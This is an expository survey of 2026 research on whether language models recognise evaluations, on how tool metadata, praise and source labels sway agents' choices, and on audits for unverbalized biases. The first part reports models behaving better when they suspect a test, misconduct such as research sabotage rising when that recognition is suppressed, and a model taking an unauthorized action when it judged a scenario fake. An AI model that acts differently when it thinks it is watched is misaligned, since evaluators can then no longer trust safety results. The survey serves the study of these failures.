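In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors. These scores measure what a model can work out when asked, which is probably more than it would notice unprompted.

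The answers also depended on which model had written the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models write replies in real coding conversations and then judge one another's transcripts. None of the transcripts came from a test, but the average "evaluation" score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.41 for transcripts by Claude Opus, 0.53 for GPT and 0.60 for Gemini. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with the judging model's own text did not remove the effect.

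A study that takes its test transcripts from one model and its real conversations from another may therefore partly measure how well a model recognizes writing styles. The pooled chest X-rays had the same flaw, because a model could recognize which hospital an image came from. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same model family as the judge.

### A probe that detected multiple choice

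Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness on benchmark questions and real chats, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the effects of layout and purpose in Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark questions came from three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, and the real requests were the first messages of chats that users had shared. Both groups had 1,076 prompts of similar length.

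Devbunova then had another language model rewrite real requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The study also used opening lines from a benchmark of everyday dialogues, which are test material without the usual test layout. The table shows how often two probes classified each group as a test.

| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines from a benchmark | Real requests | Real requests in test layout |
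|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and real requests | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to detect the layout. When the real requests were rewritten in formal academic prose without the layout, the probe still classified almost all of them as real use, so a formal tone alone was not enough to make the probe classify a request as a test.

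The second probe was much more accurate, and Devbunova concludes that it learned a real signal of context. However, its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, so it may only have learned to recognize the groups. The dialogue lines did not include the question that had made them part of a test, so a model had little evidence that they came from one. The rewritten requests may all carry the style of the model that rewrote them. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two collections of safety tests as a test, although a probe that had learned what tests have in common should have identified some of them.

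### Do larger models use context instead?

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their reasoning. The models were Gemma 3 at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, Phi-3 Mini and Medium, and Llama 3 8B. Another language model then sorted the explanations by the type of cue they mentioned.

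In the models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned layout or artificial details such as invented website names. In the largest models, about 60% did, and about 35% involved recognizing a known benchmark or inferring the purpose of the request.

The researchers also calculated how much each token contributed to the verdict in the two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini and 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. The researchers interpret this difference as a shift from relying on a few telltale phrases to using the whole prompt.

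This is weaker evidence than Devbunova's because Singh and Chaudhary separated format from context only in the models' explanations, not in the prompts. One of their two datasets compared school mathematics problems with real chats, so layout and purpose varied together. A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer, and larger models may simply write more sophisticated explanations. Recognizing a known benchmark also depends on an incidental cue, the question's source. A shift toward context is plausible, but testing it would require prompts that vary layout and purpose independently, given to all three sizes of Gemma.

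### Why it is "not one capability"

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, did use such prompts, on a much larger set of models. They first asked 37 open models to classify chat transcripts, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training to follow instructions mattered more than size, adding between 0.05 and 0.17 to the AUC, while a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07.

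On 5,733 prompts from Devbunova's four groups, the best AUC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 on the chat transcripts to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, so both performed at about chance level. They labeled nearly everything in a benchmark layout as a test, including the rewritten real requests. The models themselves made this mistake, so the problem is not limited to probes.

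Language models process text through a series of layers. The researchers also trained probes on each layer of 35 models to tell tests from real use. The best layer was at a median relative depth of 0.46, which is around the 15th layer in a 32-layer model. More than half of the layers come later and could use this information, but the probes do not show that they do. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) links differences in this depth to model size.

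The highest probe AUC, 0.86, came from Llama 3.2 1B, although models of that size could barely tell tests from real use when asked. Nayan and colleagues compared six such measures across the models, and only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. For instance, a model's ability to classify transcripts did not predict how well it did on the prompts that separated layout from purpose (a correlation of −0.18) or how well a probe worked on it (−0.11). A high score on one measure was a poor guide to the others, which is what they mean by "not one capability". But with only 32 to 36 models in each comparison, they could have missed correlations weaker than about 0.33.

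The only significant correlation, −0.79, was between how well a model classified transcripts and how much the framing of a harmful request changed its behavior. The models that were best at spotting tests tended to change their behavior least, even after the researchers controlled for model size. If better detection led directly to better behavior in tests, one would expect a positive correlation.

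The framing experiment used 200 harmful requests and 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests as written. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real. The models may have been responding to any hint that the stakes were high, since an effect specific to tests would not appear when the prompt described the situation as real.

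### Representing a test and mentioning it

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) separately measured internal representation, verbalization (whether the output mentions a test) and steering (adding a direction to the model's internal state to see whether the output changes). The six models were Qwen3 8B and 32B, Olmo 3 7B and 32B, Gemma 4 31B and a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron.

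They derived the direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction distinguished real chats from questions in an honesty test with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. The paired prompts had nearly the same format, which keeps layout out of the direction. But the chats and the honesty questions differed in format, so layout may still have raised the AUC.

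The models rarely mentioned testing. Each gave three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the honesty test, and at least 93.9% of every model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The correlation between the internal signal and what the model wrote stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. This doesn't rule out a stronger connection, because all the prompts came from one test and there were few mentions to predict.

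Steering did affect what models wrote. In the four models the researchers tried, steering the internal state toward "evaluator" raised the average verbalization score by 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. But they had built the steering direction from sentences about an AI evaluator, so adding it may simply have made the models more likely to write about evaluators.

Olmo's developers publish versions from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could also see when the signal appeared. The base versions, which had been pretrained but not yet trained as assistants, already represented the difference between tests and chats. At that stage the signal probably reflects differences between kinds of text more than anything about the model's own situation. The first stage of assistant training strengthened the signal, and its direction barely changed after that. The share of Olmo 3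 32B's answers that mentioned testing rose from 0.9% in the base version to 6.1% in the final one.

### What happens when developers suppress the signal

A model does no harm by mentioning that it is being tested, but it matters how the model would behave if it did not recognize the test. Developers have tried to find out by suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested. They report the results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

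Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Sonnet 4.5 said in more than 80% of them that it seemed to be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Researchers then suppressed 14 internal directions related to testing or fiction, one at a time. Each suppression made the model mention testing less often. The misconduct rate rose to 8–9% at most and was between 0 and 5% for most directions. Suppressing ten random directions produced no misconduct, so the increase was not caused by disturbing the model in just any way. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a higher misconduct rate of roughly 11% without any suppression.

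Suppressing the directions linked to test recognition raised misconduct from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misconduct stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression. Anthropic concludes that the model's good conduct depends partly on recognizing tests. It adds that the model need not be acting deceptively, since recognizing a test might remind it of its ethical principles. Some of the directions may also mix test recognition with ethics, in which case suppressing them would weaken both.

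Later results are equally mixed. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression made the model more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. In Llama 3.1 8B, Nayan and colleagues found the reverse of the Sonnet result. Steering toward "real use" lowered the success rate of harmful requests, and steering toward "test" raised it, by up to 7.5 percentage points.

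Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, researchers used a tool that describes a model's internal states in words. They applied it mostly to transcripts from an early version that monitoring had flagged. In some cases the model appeared to recognize a test, did not mention it and behaved well. In others it appeared to think the situation was fake and took an unauthorized action. The card gives no rates for either pattern.

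### How much is format, and what evaluators change

A measurement can suggest evaluation awareness for several reasons other than the model recognizing a test. The table lists the main ones and the controls for them.

| Possible cue | Control | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Vary layout and purpose independently | Devbunova; Nayan and colleagues |
| Length | Match the lengths of test and real prompts | Devbunova |
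| Wording | Rewrite the same prompts | Devbunova; Nayan and colleagues |
| Writer of the transcript | Compare transcripts from the same model family | Li and colleagues |

None of these studies used all four controls. For open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, much of the apparent test recognition seems to be layout recognition, because it mostly disappeared when layout and purpose varied independently. Nayan and colleagues did find that a probe kept an AUC of at least 0.98 when they paraphrased its test prompts, even where the model's own answers collapsed. But paraphrasing preserves a prompt's subject, so the probe may have relied on the subject.

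The strongest commercial models probably use other cues as well. Multiple-choice layout can't explain why Sonnet 4.5 recognized long scenarios about company e-mails as tests. Several of the directions Anthropic suppressed were associated with fake or fictional content, which suggests the scenarios seemed artificial. Artificiality is still an incidental cue if it comes from how someone wrote the test. It is harder to remove when the situation itself is unlikely, as when the model could delete evidence of wrongdoing without leaving a trace.

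According to jeibros in *Claude knows when you're testing it*, Anthropic researchers found signs of unspoken test recognition in 16% to 26% of safety-test transcripts and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. These signs decreased when the researchers rewrote the test prompts to look more like real requests.

Anthropic has also begun building tests from real work. For Claude Sonnet 5, it compared its tests with employees' coding sessions in two ways. Probes could distinguish fully invented tests from real sessions, but could not distinguish tests derived from real sessions. When asked, the model could identify the derived tests to some extent, but not invented tasks in a working coding environment. Anthropic attributes the disagreement to real sessions that Sonnet 5 had not produced itself, which the two methods scored differently. The writer's style may therefore have affected this comparison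 too. Tests also can't be built this way for some dangerous situations, because there are no real sessions to copy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Because these tasks came from real work, they should contain fewer cues that reveal a test than invented tasks do. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

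Evaluators sometimes decide not to rely on a test. According to the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld full results from one set of extreme scenarios because the model had often recognized them as tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model for a similar reason.

Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognizable each test is alongside its results. Nayan and colleagues suggest giving models matched versions of a prompt, some resembling a test and others resembling real use. They also suggest varying the layout and including identical harmless prompts to measure random variation. In their study, that variation averaged 0.14 percentage points, far less than the framing effects.

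Better tests before release may not be enough. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that if future models exhibit much less bad behavior, ordinary pre-release tests won't show whether they have improved or have learned to avoid detection. Finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

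## Agents that choose tools and products by how they are listed

An *agent* is a language model that acts by calling software tools over several steps. It never sees a tool's code, so it has to choose tools using only their *tool metadata*, which consists of a name, a description and a list of the inputs, or parameters, that the tool accepts.

Many applications connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The application gets a list of tools from each connected server and passes the lists to the model with the user's request. The servers may belong to different companies. The model chooses a tool and fills in its parameters, and the application runs it. If two tools do the same job, the model can tell them apart only by their listings and the order in which they appear. Developers write descriptions to explain what a tool does, so a description should affect the choice.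 Parameter names, however, are meant to show the model how to call a tool it has already chosen.

### Changing one field at a time

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools. Of the e-mail tools, 169 were named "send_email", and these had 78 different sets of parameters between them. To see whether such differences affect which tool a model picks, the researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five tasks: sending an e-mail, checking the weather, placing an order, reporting a software problem and proposing a change to a program's code.

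Each request came with two, three or five tools that could all do the job. The tools differed in only one field (server name, tool name, description or parameters), and each appeared in every position equally often. The researchers analyzed the choices with a *conditional logit* model, which gives each tool a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(tool *i*) = e^(β*x*ᵢ + γᵢ) / [sum over all tools *j* of e^(β*x*ⱼ + γⱼ)].

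Here *x* is 1 if the tool has the form under test, such as the more common parameter names, and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β measures how strongly the model favors that form, and γ measures how strongly it favors the tool's position. With two tools and no position effect, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models.

Suppose position has no effect, so every γ is zero, and one of three tools has the favored parameters. The median size of the parameter effect, among the statistically clear estimates, was 3.82. If β has that value, the favored tool's term is e^3.82, or about 45.6, and the other two terms are each e^0 = 1. The model then picks the favored tool with a probability of 45.6 / 47.6, or about 96%, compared with 33% by chance. For server names the median was 1.48, which would give 69%.

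Models generally chose tools with several separate parameters over tools with one parameter that bundled everything. When reporting a software problem, all five models did so in at least 93% of trials with three tools. Descriptions that explained the parameters also tended to make a tool more likely to be chosen. Tool names rarely mattered. When only the names differed in the software-problem task, every model except Gemini picked the first tool listed in 79% to 96% of trials.

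The clearest result came from renaming the e-mail tool's "to" parameter. With two tools on the list, calling it "recipient_id" cut the tool's selection rate to between 1% and 10%, where an even split would be 50%. Calling it "receiver" left the rate at 35% to 51%, although that word appeared in none of the requests, so the models weren't just matching words. "Recipient_id" suggests an internal code such as an account number, and the users had given an e-mail address, so avoiding the tool was a sensible guess without more information. When the researchers attached the same explanation of each parameter to both tools, the penalty almost disappeared.

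In a control experiment, only one of two e-mail tools had an optional field for sending a copy (CC) to someone else. When the user didn't ask for a copy, the models chose the first tool on the list in 81% to 100% of trials. When the user did ask for one, all five models chose the tool with the CC field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

Li and colleagues then combined the two experiments by giving the CC tool the "recipient_id" parameter. Gemini and Qwen still chose the tool in every trial. GPT, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, they picked a tool that could not send the copy the user had asked for.

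These figures come from single requests, with the models' reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. More reasoning might prevent some of the errors.

### Breaking a tie or making a mistake

If two tools do the job equally well, the user loses nothing when the model chooses the one with familiar parameter names, but does lose out if a cue leads the model to a tool that can't do the job. A strong preference between equal tools is weak evidence that this will happen, because models that nearly always picked the first tool stopped doing so when the request ruled that tool out. A test for real mistakes therefore has to include a clearly worse option.

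*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, pairs of tool listings in which one tool had added praise. There were four kinds of praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool" or a claim of popularity among developers, and none gave facts about what the tool could do. All four together raised the tool's selection rate by 44 percentage points in nano and 43 in mini. Nano's rate rose from 53% to 96%, which multiplies the odds by about 23. This corresponds to a conditional logit coefficient of about 3.1, not far below the typical parameter effect, though the models and tasks were different.

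A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, increased a tool's selection rate no more than a single superlative did. When the listings were identical, both models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Praise could outweigh position for nano, which chose a praised tool in second place 98% of the time and an unpraised tool in first place 76% of the time. For mini, these rates were 82% and 86%, so praise and position had about the same effect.

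The tools in these comparisons could all do the job, but Wang also added the praise to tools that could not. When the tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it, with or without praise. When the tool's numerical limit was too low for the request, praise raised the average rate at which nano chose it from 16% to 51% across the first four tasks below. The last two tasks come from a group that Wang held back until the analysis was settled.

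| What the user needed | Limit of the praised tool | Limit of the other tool | Nano chose the unsuitable tool without praise | With praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| 15 search results | 5 | 20 | 8% | 68% |
| A meeting for 40 people | 5 | 100 | 5% | 35% |
| An e-mail to 120 people | 3 | 500 | 0% | 20% |
| A program that runs for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
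| Analysis of 250,000 rows | 1,000 | 10 million | 3% | 13% |

The model did worst when it had to convert units, such as between megabytes and gigabytes, or when the shortfall was small. It seems to follow praise over the intended feature when that feature is hard to read, though six tasks are too few to establish this. The larger model, mini, was much more reliable. Wang tested it on four tasks, and it made this error only in web search, where praise raised its error rate from 0% to 43%. Still larger models may rarely make this error. In 28% of trials in an earlier exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a praised search tool that returned 5 results over one that returned 10, but that request only implied that more results would be better.

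The overall effect of praise was somewhat smaller on the held-back tasks, at 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. Wang also calls the results provisional, because independent raters had not finished checking that the praise contained no factual claims.

An agent's choice between equivalent tools matters to the companies behind them, which may earn money from each request, even when it makes no difference to the user. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models ten groups of five interchangeable services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. It measured bias as the share of choices that would have to move to another service for all five to be equally popular. A model that always picked the same service would score 80%. The seven models scored between 25% and 37% on average, and five of them tended to favor the same services, so a company neglected by one model could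 not count on the others to make up the lost requests.

Services were usually chosen more often when their descriptions resembled the request. But seven features of the services, including the length and readability of their descriptions, together explained less than 40% of the variation in popularity. Some of the rest may come from preferences learned in training, which are not visible in the listing. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on 3.5 million tokens of text about one service, that service's share of choices rose from 0.6% to about 13%.

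### What shopping agents respond to

Products usually differ in price and quality, so a shopping agent has more information to base its choice on than a model choosing between two identical e-mail tools. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one for a typical buyer.

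They also used a conditional logit model, whose coefficients imply that GPT-4.1, shown eight identical products, would pick the top-left one 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4%, where chance would give 12.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the top-left product only 11% of the time and its neighbor in the second column 27%. All three models favored the top row. The position effects remained when the agents received a plain ranked list of data instead of a web page, so the page's appearance can't be the only cause. A "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product, and an endorsement from the shop made them more likely to choose it.

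Some choices were clearly wrong. When the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated one 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Larger rating differences produced fewer errors, much as wide margins did in Wang's experiment.

Allouah and colleagues also had another AI rewrite a product's description using information about competitors' sales. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. That is far less than the 43 points Wang measured, probably because the AI shoppers in this study could also compare prices and ratings across eight products.

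Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models on pairs of similar products, each on its own web page. They added a line of text below one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a statement that the review site Wirecutter recommended it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often some of the models chose the product with the added line.

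| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with equal prices and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1 | 0 |
| 30 people | 10 | not tested |

The line had no effect on GPT-4.1 Nano because that model almost always bought the first product it saw. For most of the other models, the line had a much larger effect when price and rating didn't distinguish the products, so much of its effect was to break ties.

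Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more susceptible to such influences than people. Their data support this less clearly for the added lines, since nine of the 17 models reacted less than the human participants did in ordinary pairs. The difference is much clearer for customer ratings, where a higher rating made 14 of the models 34 to 81 points more likely to choose a product, compared with 5 points for people. Unlike a product's position, which carries no information about the product, ratings carry some information about quality and one of the added lines offered a second item free, so responding to these is not always a fault.

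### When only the source marker changes

Source labels can alter an agent's actions as well as a model's answers. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, assembled 450 tasks, each with one correct next action. They specified that the user's current request and trusted records could determine that action, but old records and outside notes could not.

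They then added one statement to each prompt and changed only its source marker, from trusted and current to untrusted and external. Some statements supported the correct action, while others competed with it, such as "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items" when the customer wanted an exchange. Across five open models, the chosen tool or parameter value differed between the two markers in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one.

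The models are supposed to consider a statement's source, so a choice that changes with the source marker is not automatically an error. Changing a competing statement's marker from trusted to untrusted turned a wrong choice into a correct one in 4.0% of cases and did the reverse in 1.2%. The influence a statement still has when marked untrusted is a better measure of the problem. The models were wrong in 6.7% of cases without a competing statement and in 9.5% with one marked untrusted. Most of the changed actions came from two models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

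Even a correct action can depend on the wrong evidence. In one task, the user's current request was for two bags and an old preference was for four. Given both, Qwen3-4B chose two. It chose four when the researchers removed the current request, and two again when they also removed the old preference. The request had apparently masked the old preference's influence, so the agent would have passed a test that only counts correct results.

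Liao and colleagues found this pattern in 2.4% of their comparisons. Removing the request also removes information the agent needs, so falling back on an old preference may sometimes be reasonable. The tasks were deliberately confusing, so the rates don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use. People also disagree about which evidence should count. A panel of outside annotators agreed with the researchers' labels 78.9% of the time.

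### Predicting the effect of a long reading list

An agent's early choices can determine what it reads later. For example, the search tool it picks determines which documents it gets, and those documents may favor one side. Measuring this effect by running a long task repeatedly is expensive. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tested whether a much shorter audit could predict it.

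The models read five posts in favor of office work or five in favor of remote work, then made six workplace decisions, such as where to hire. Each decision had three options, scored from 0 (office) to 2 (remote). The audit's result is the average score after the office posts minus the average after the remote posts, so a negative number means the posts shifted decisions toward the side they favored. Usman then repeated the test with 45 different posts: 35 took one side and 10 were neutral.

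Three models that weren't used to design the audit made the six decisions, giving 18 comparisons. The short result predicted the long one well, with a rank correlation of 0.855. Its average error was 0.167, compared with 0.436 for a prediction that the posts would have no effect. Usman counted an effect as substantial if it passed 0.20. The audit flagged 9 of the 13 comparisons with substantial effects and raised no false alarms. Because it missed the other four, a low score doesn't rule out a substantial effect.

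The evidence is much weaker for agents already in use. Usman also tested three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. The audit again ranked the effects of the 45 documents accurately, but the effects were small, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest was 0.40 on the two-point scale, from only 20 repetitions, so a moderate effect remains possible. Codex wraps the model in other software, and the experiment can't show whether the model or that software made the agent more resistant.

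The short audit also did not clearly predict the results when the open models received all the documents at once, as they would from a search system. The posts were all synthetic and about one subject. Users often want a model to change its mind in response to evidence, but the danger is that it will treat a one-sided selection as representative.

### What changes when the model acts

Tool providers and shops write the metadata that agents choose by and profit from being chosen, whereas the maker of an X-ray machine gains nothing if its images look more like fractures to a computer. Wang uses a simple game to explain why ordinary providers would fill their listings with praise. Each provider gains by adding it, whatever the others do. If they all add it, their shares return to where they started, and each has spent resources on text that gives the agent no useful information. Several research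 groups have shown that providers can go further and capture agents' choices with listings designed to do so.

Sellers may also have to keep adjusting their listings, because a model update could shift a shop's sales overnight even if its products and customers stayed the same. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from choosing products in the bottom row more often to choosing those in the top row more often.

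An agent also acts on its choice. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad recommendation, but an agent may already have bought the product or sent the message. Some mistakes are easy to notice. A tool with a 5 MB limit will probably reject a 300 MB file, and the agent can try another. But a search tool that returns five results instead of fifteen produces no error message, and the agent may write a report from incomplete evidence. Li and colleagues, like Wang, recorded which tool a model called but did not run the tool, so we can't tell from their results how often agents notice mistakes and recover.

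Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent makes ten choices and has a 3% chance of picking an unsuitable tool each time, the chance of at least one bad pick is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors probably aren't independent, since an early choice of source affects the information the agent has at every later step. A bad pick may not be apparent from the final result, and the agent's stated reasons may omit the cue that led to it.

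### Remedies and how well they worked

| Remedy | Measured result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Have a model discard unsuitable tools, then pick one of the rest at random | 99.6% of the tools it kept were suitable, and it kept 88.6% of the suitable ones | Blankenstein and colleagues |
| Put limits in separate fields and remove the sales text | GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices on numeric limits rose from 49% to 88% | Wang |
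| Label the promoted tool "Sponsored" | Four of five models chose it 26 to 34 points less often | Wang |
| Warn the model that some tools are commercial partners | One of five models chose the promoted tool less often, by 12 points | Wang |
| Tell the model to ignore position | No significant improvement | Allouah and colleagues |
| Tell the agent that the user distrusts expert recommendations | The effect of the added lines nearly disappeared | Cherep and colleagues |
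| State which sources may decide an action | Errors with an untrusted competing statement fell from 14.9% to 9.5% | Liao and colleagues |
| Warn the model that the selection of documents may be one-sided | No reliable improvement | Usman |

The instructions that worked gave the model information it needed for the decision, such as what the user cared about or which sources had authority. Instructions to distrust or disregard a cue, such as the instruction to ignore collection dates, mostly failed. But these experiments used different models and measures, so the pattern is only suggestive. Results also varied widely between models: stating which sources may determine an action cut Mistral's errors from 20.8% to 2.7% but had no measurable effect on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Telling an agent about a preference can also make it give that preference too much weight. When Cherep and colleagues told models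 that the user valued expert recommendations, the models followed those recommendations almost regardless of price and rating.

Changing the listings does not depend on the model following an instruction. Putting limits in separate fields helped nano mainly by weakening the effect of praise. Without praise, nano was already right 84% of the time when limits appeared in ordinary sentences. With praise beside the fields, it was right 75% of the time, so a tool directory would also need to remove the sales text. Mini benefited only from removing that text. Someone would also have to check the fields, since a provider could enter a false limit. Wang did not test any way of checking them.

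Random selection addresses favoritism directly, but the model that discards unsuitable tools reads the same listings, so praise next to a small numeric limit might mislead it too. That model also missed a larger share of the suitable tools when there were few of them, keeping only 77% when there were two. Random selection gives each provider a fair share of requests, but it doesn't find the cheapest or fastest tool for the user. For that, the agent would need data on how the tools perform, which a provider's listing may not contain.

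## Counterfactual audits and the reasons models leave out

Most of the audits described so far tested a detail that someone already suspected might matter, such as a hospital, a date or a parameter name. An auditor with no such suspicion could look for clues in the model's chain of thought, but the language-model judges that favored texts labeled as human mentioned the label in at most 2% of their explanations.

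In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) present an automatic search for *unverbalized factors*, which change a model's decisions but don't appear in the reasons it gives. The search needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The researchers call these factors biases, meaning any systematic shift in decisions, and leave users to judge whether a shift is unfair.

### Searching for a cue nobody has named

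They tried the search on three yes-or-no tasks: whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 synthetic applications) or admit a student (1,500 synthetic applications). It works as follows:

1. Software sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each group.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o3, reads those 30 inputs and proposes factors that might sway a biased evaluator. It never sees the tested model's answers. Its instructions tell it to watch for things that shouldn't matter, with "protected attributes or incidental metadata" as examples.
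3. For each factor, another model writes two versions of an input, one with more of the factor and one with less. A third model rates a sample of these pairs and discards the factor unless at least 75% of them differ in little else.
4. The tested model decides on a sample of original inputs. The search drops any factor that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
5. The tested model decides on the paired versions, starting with about 200 inputs and doubling the number at each stage. The search drops a factor if the model cites it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped, or if it has almost no chance of becoming statistically significant.
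6. The search reports the remaining factors whose effect is significant after a correction for the number of factors tested.

A fact counts as cited only if the response presents it as a reason for the decision. Mentioning an applicant's fluent Spanish in a résumé summary doesn't count.

The significance test is *McNemar's test*, from 1947, which suits paired yes-or-no results. It ignores pairs in which both versions received the same decision. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model accepted only the first version, and *c* the number in which it accepted only the second. If the factor made no difference, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, like a coin toss, so *b* and *c* should be close. The test measures how far apart they are:

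χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, made the same decision on both profiles in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. It advanced only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black name in 443. The formula gives 509² / 1,396, or about 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The size of the effect, which the formula does not measure, is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

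An auditor who tests many factors will find some apparent effects by chance. In the loan audit of Claude Sonnet 4, 84 factors reached the paired test. With the usual 5% threshold, about four of them would pass even if none had any effect. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each factor needed a p-value below 0.05 / 84, or about 0.0006. The early stages, which had less data, used even stricter thresholds.

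| Stage of the loan audit of Claude Sonnet 4 | Factors left |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 256 |
| After removing duplicates | 191 |
| After discarding factors whose edits changed too much else | 152 |
| After dropping those the model cited on original applications | 84 |
| After dropping those it cited when its decision flipped | 25 |
| Statistically significant | 3 |

### What the search found

The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Across all three tasks, Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 unverbalized factors, counting each model and each version of a factor separately. These factors moved acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. The study cost about $5,000, or $97 per factor.

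| Task | Gender | Race, ethnicity or religion | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 points | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 points | Spanish ability: 1 model, 4.0 points |
| Loans | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 points | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 points | English proficiency: 3 models, 2.1–4.8 points; formal tone: 2 models, 3.3–4.4 points |
| Admissions | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 points | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 points | none |

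Every gender effect favored women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favored the minority group. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

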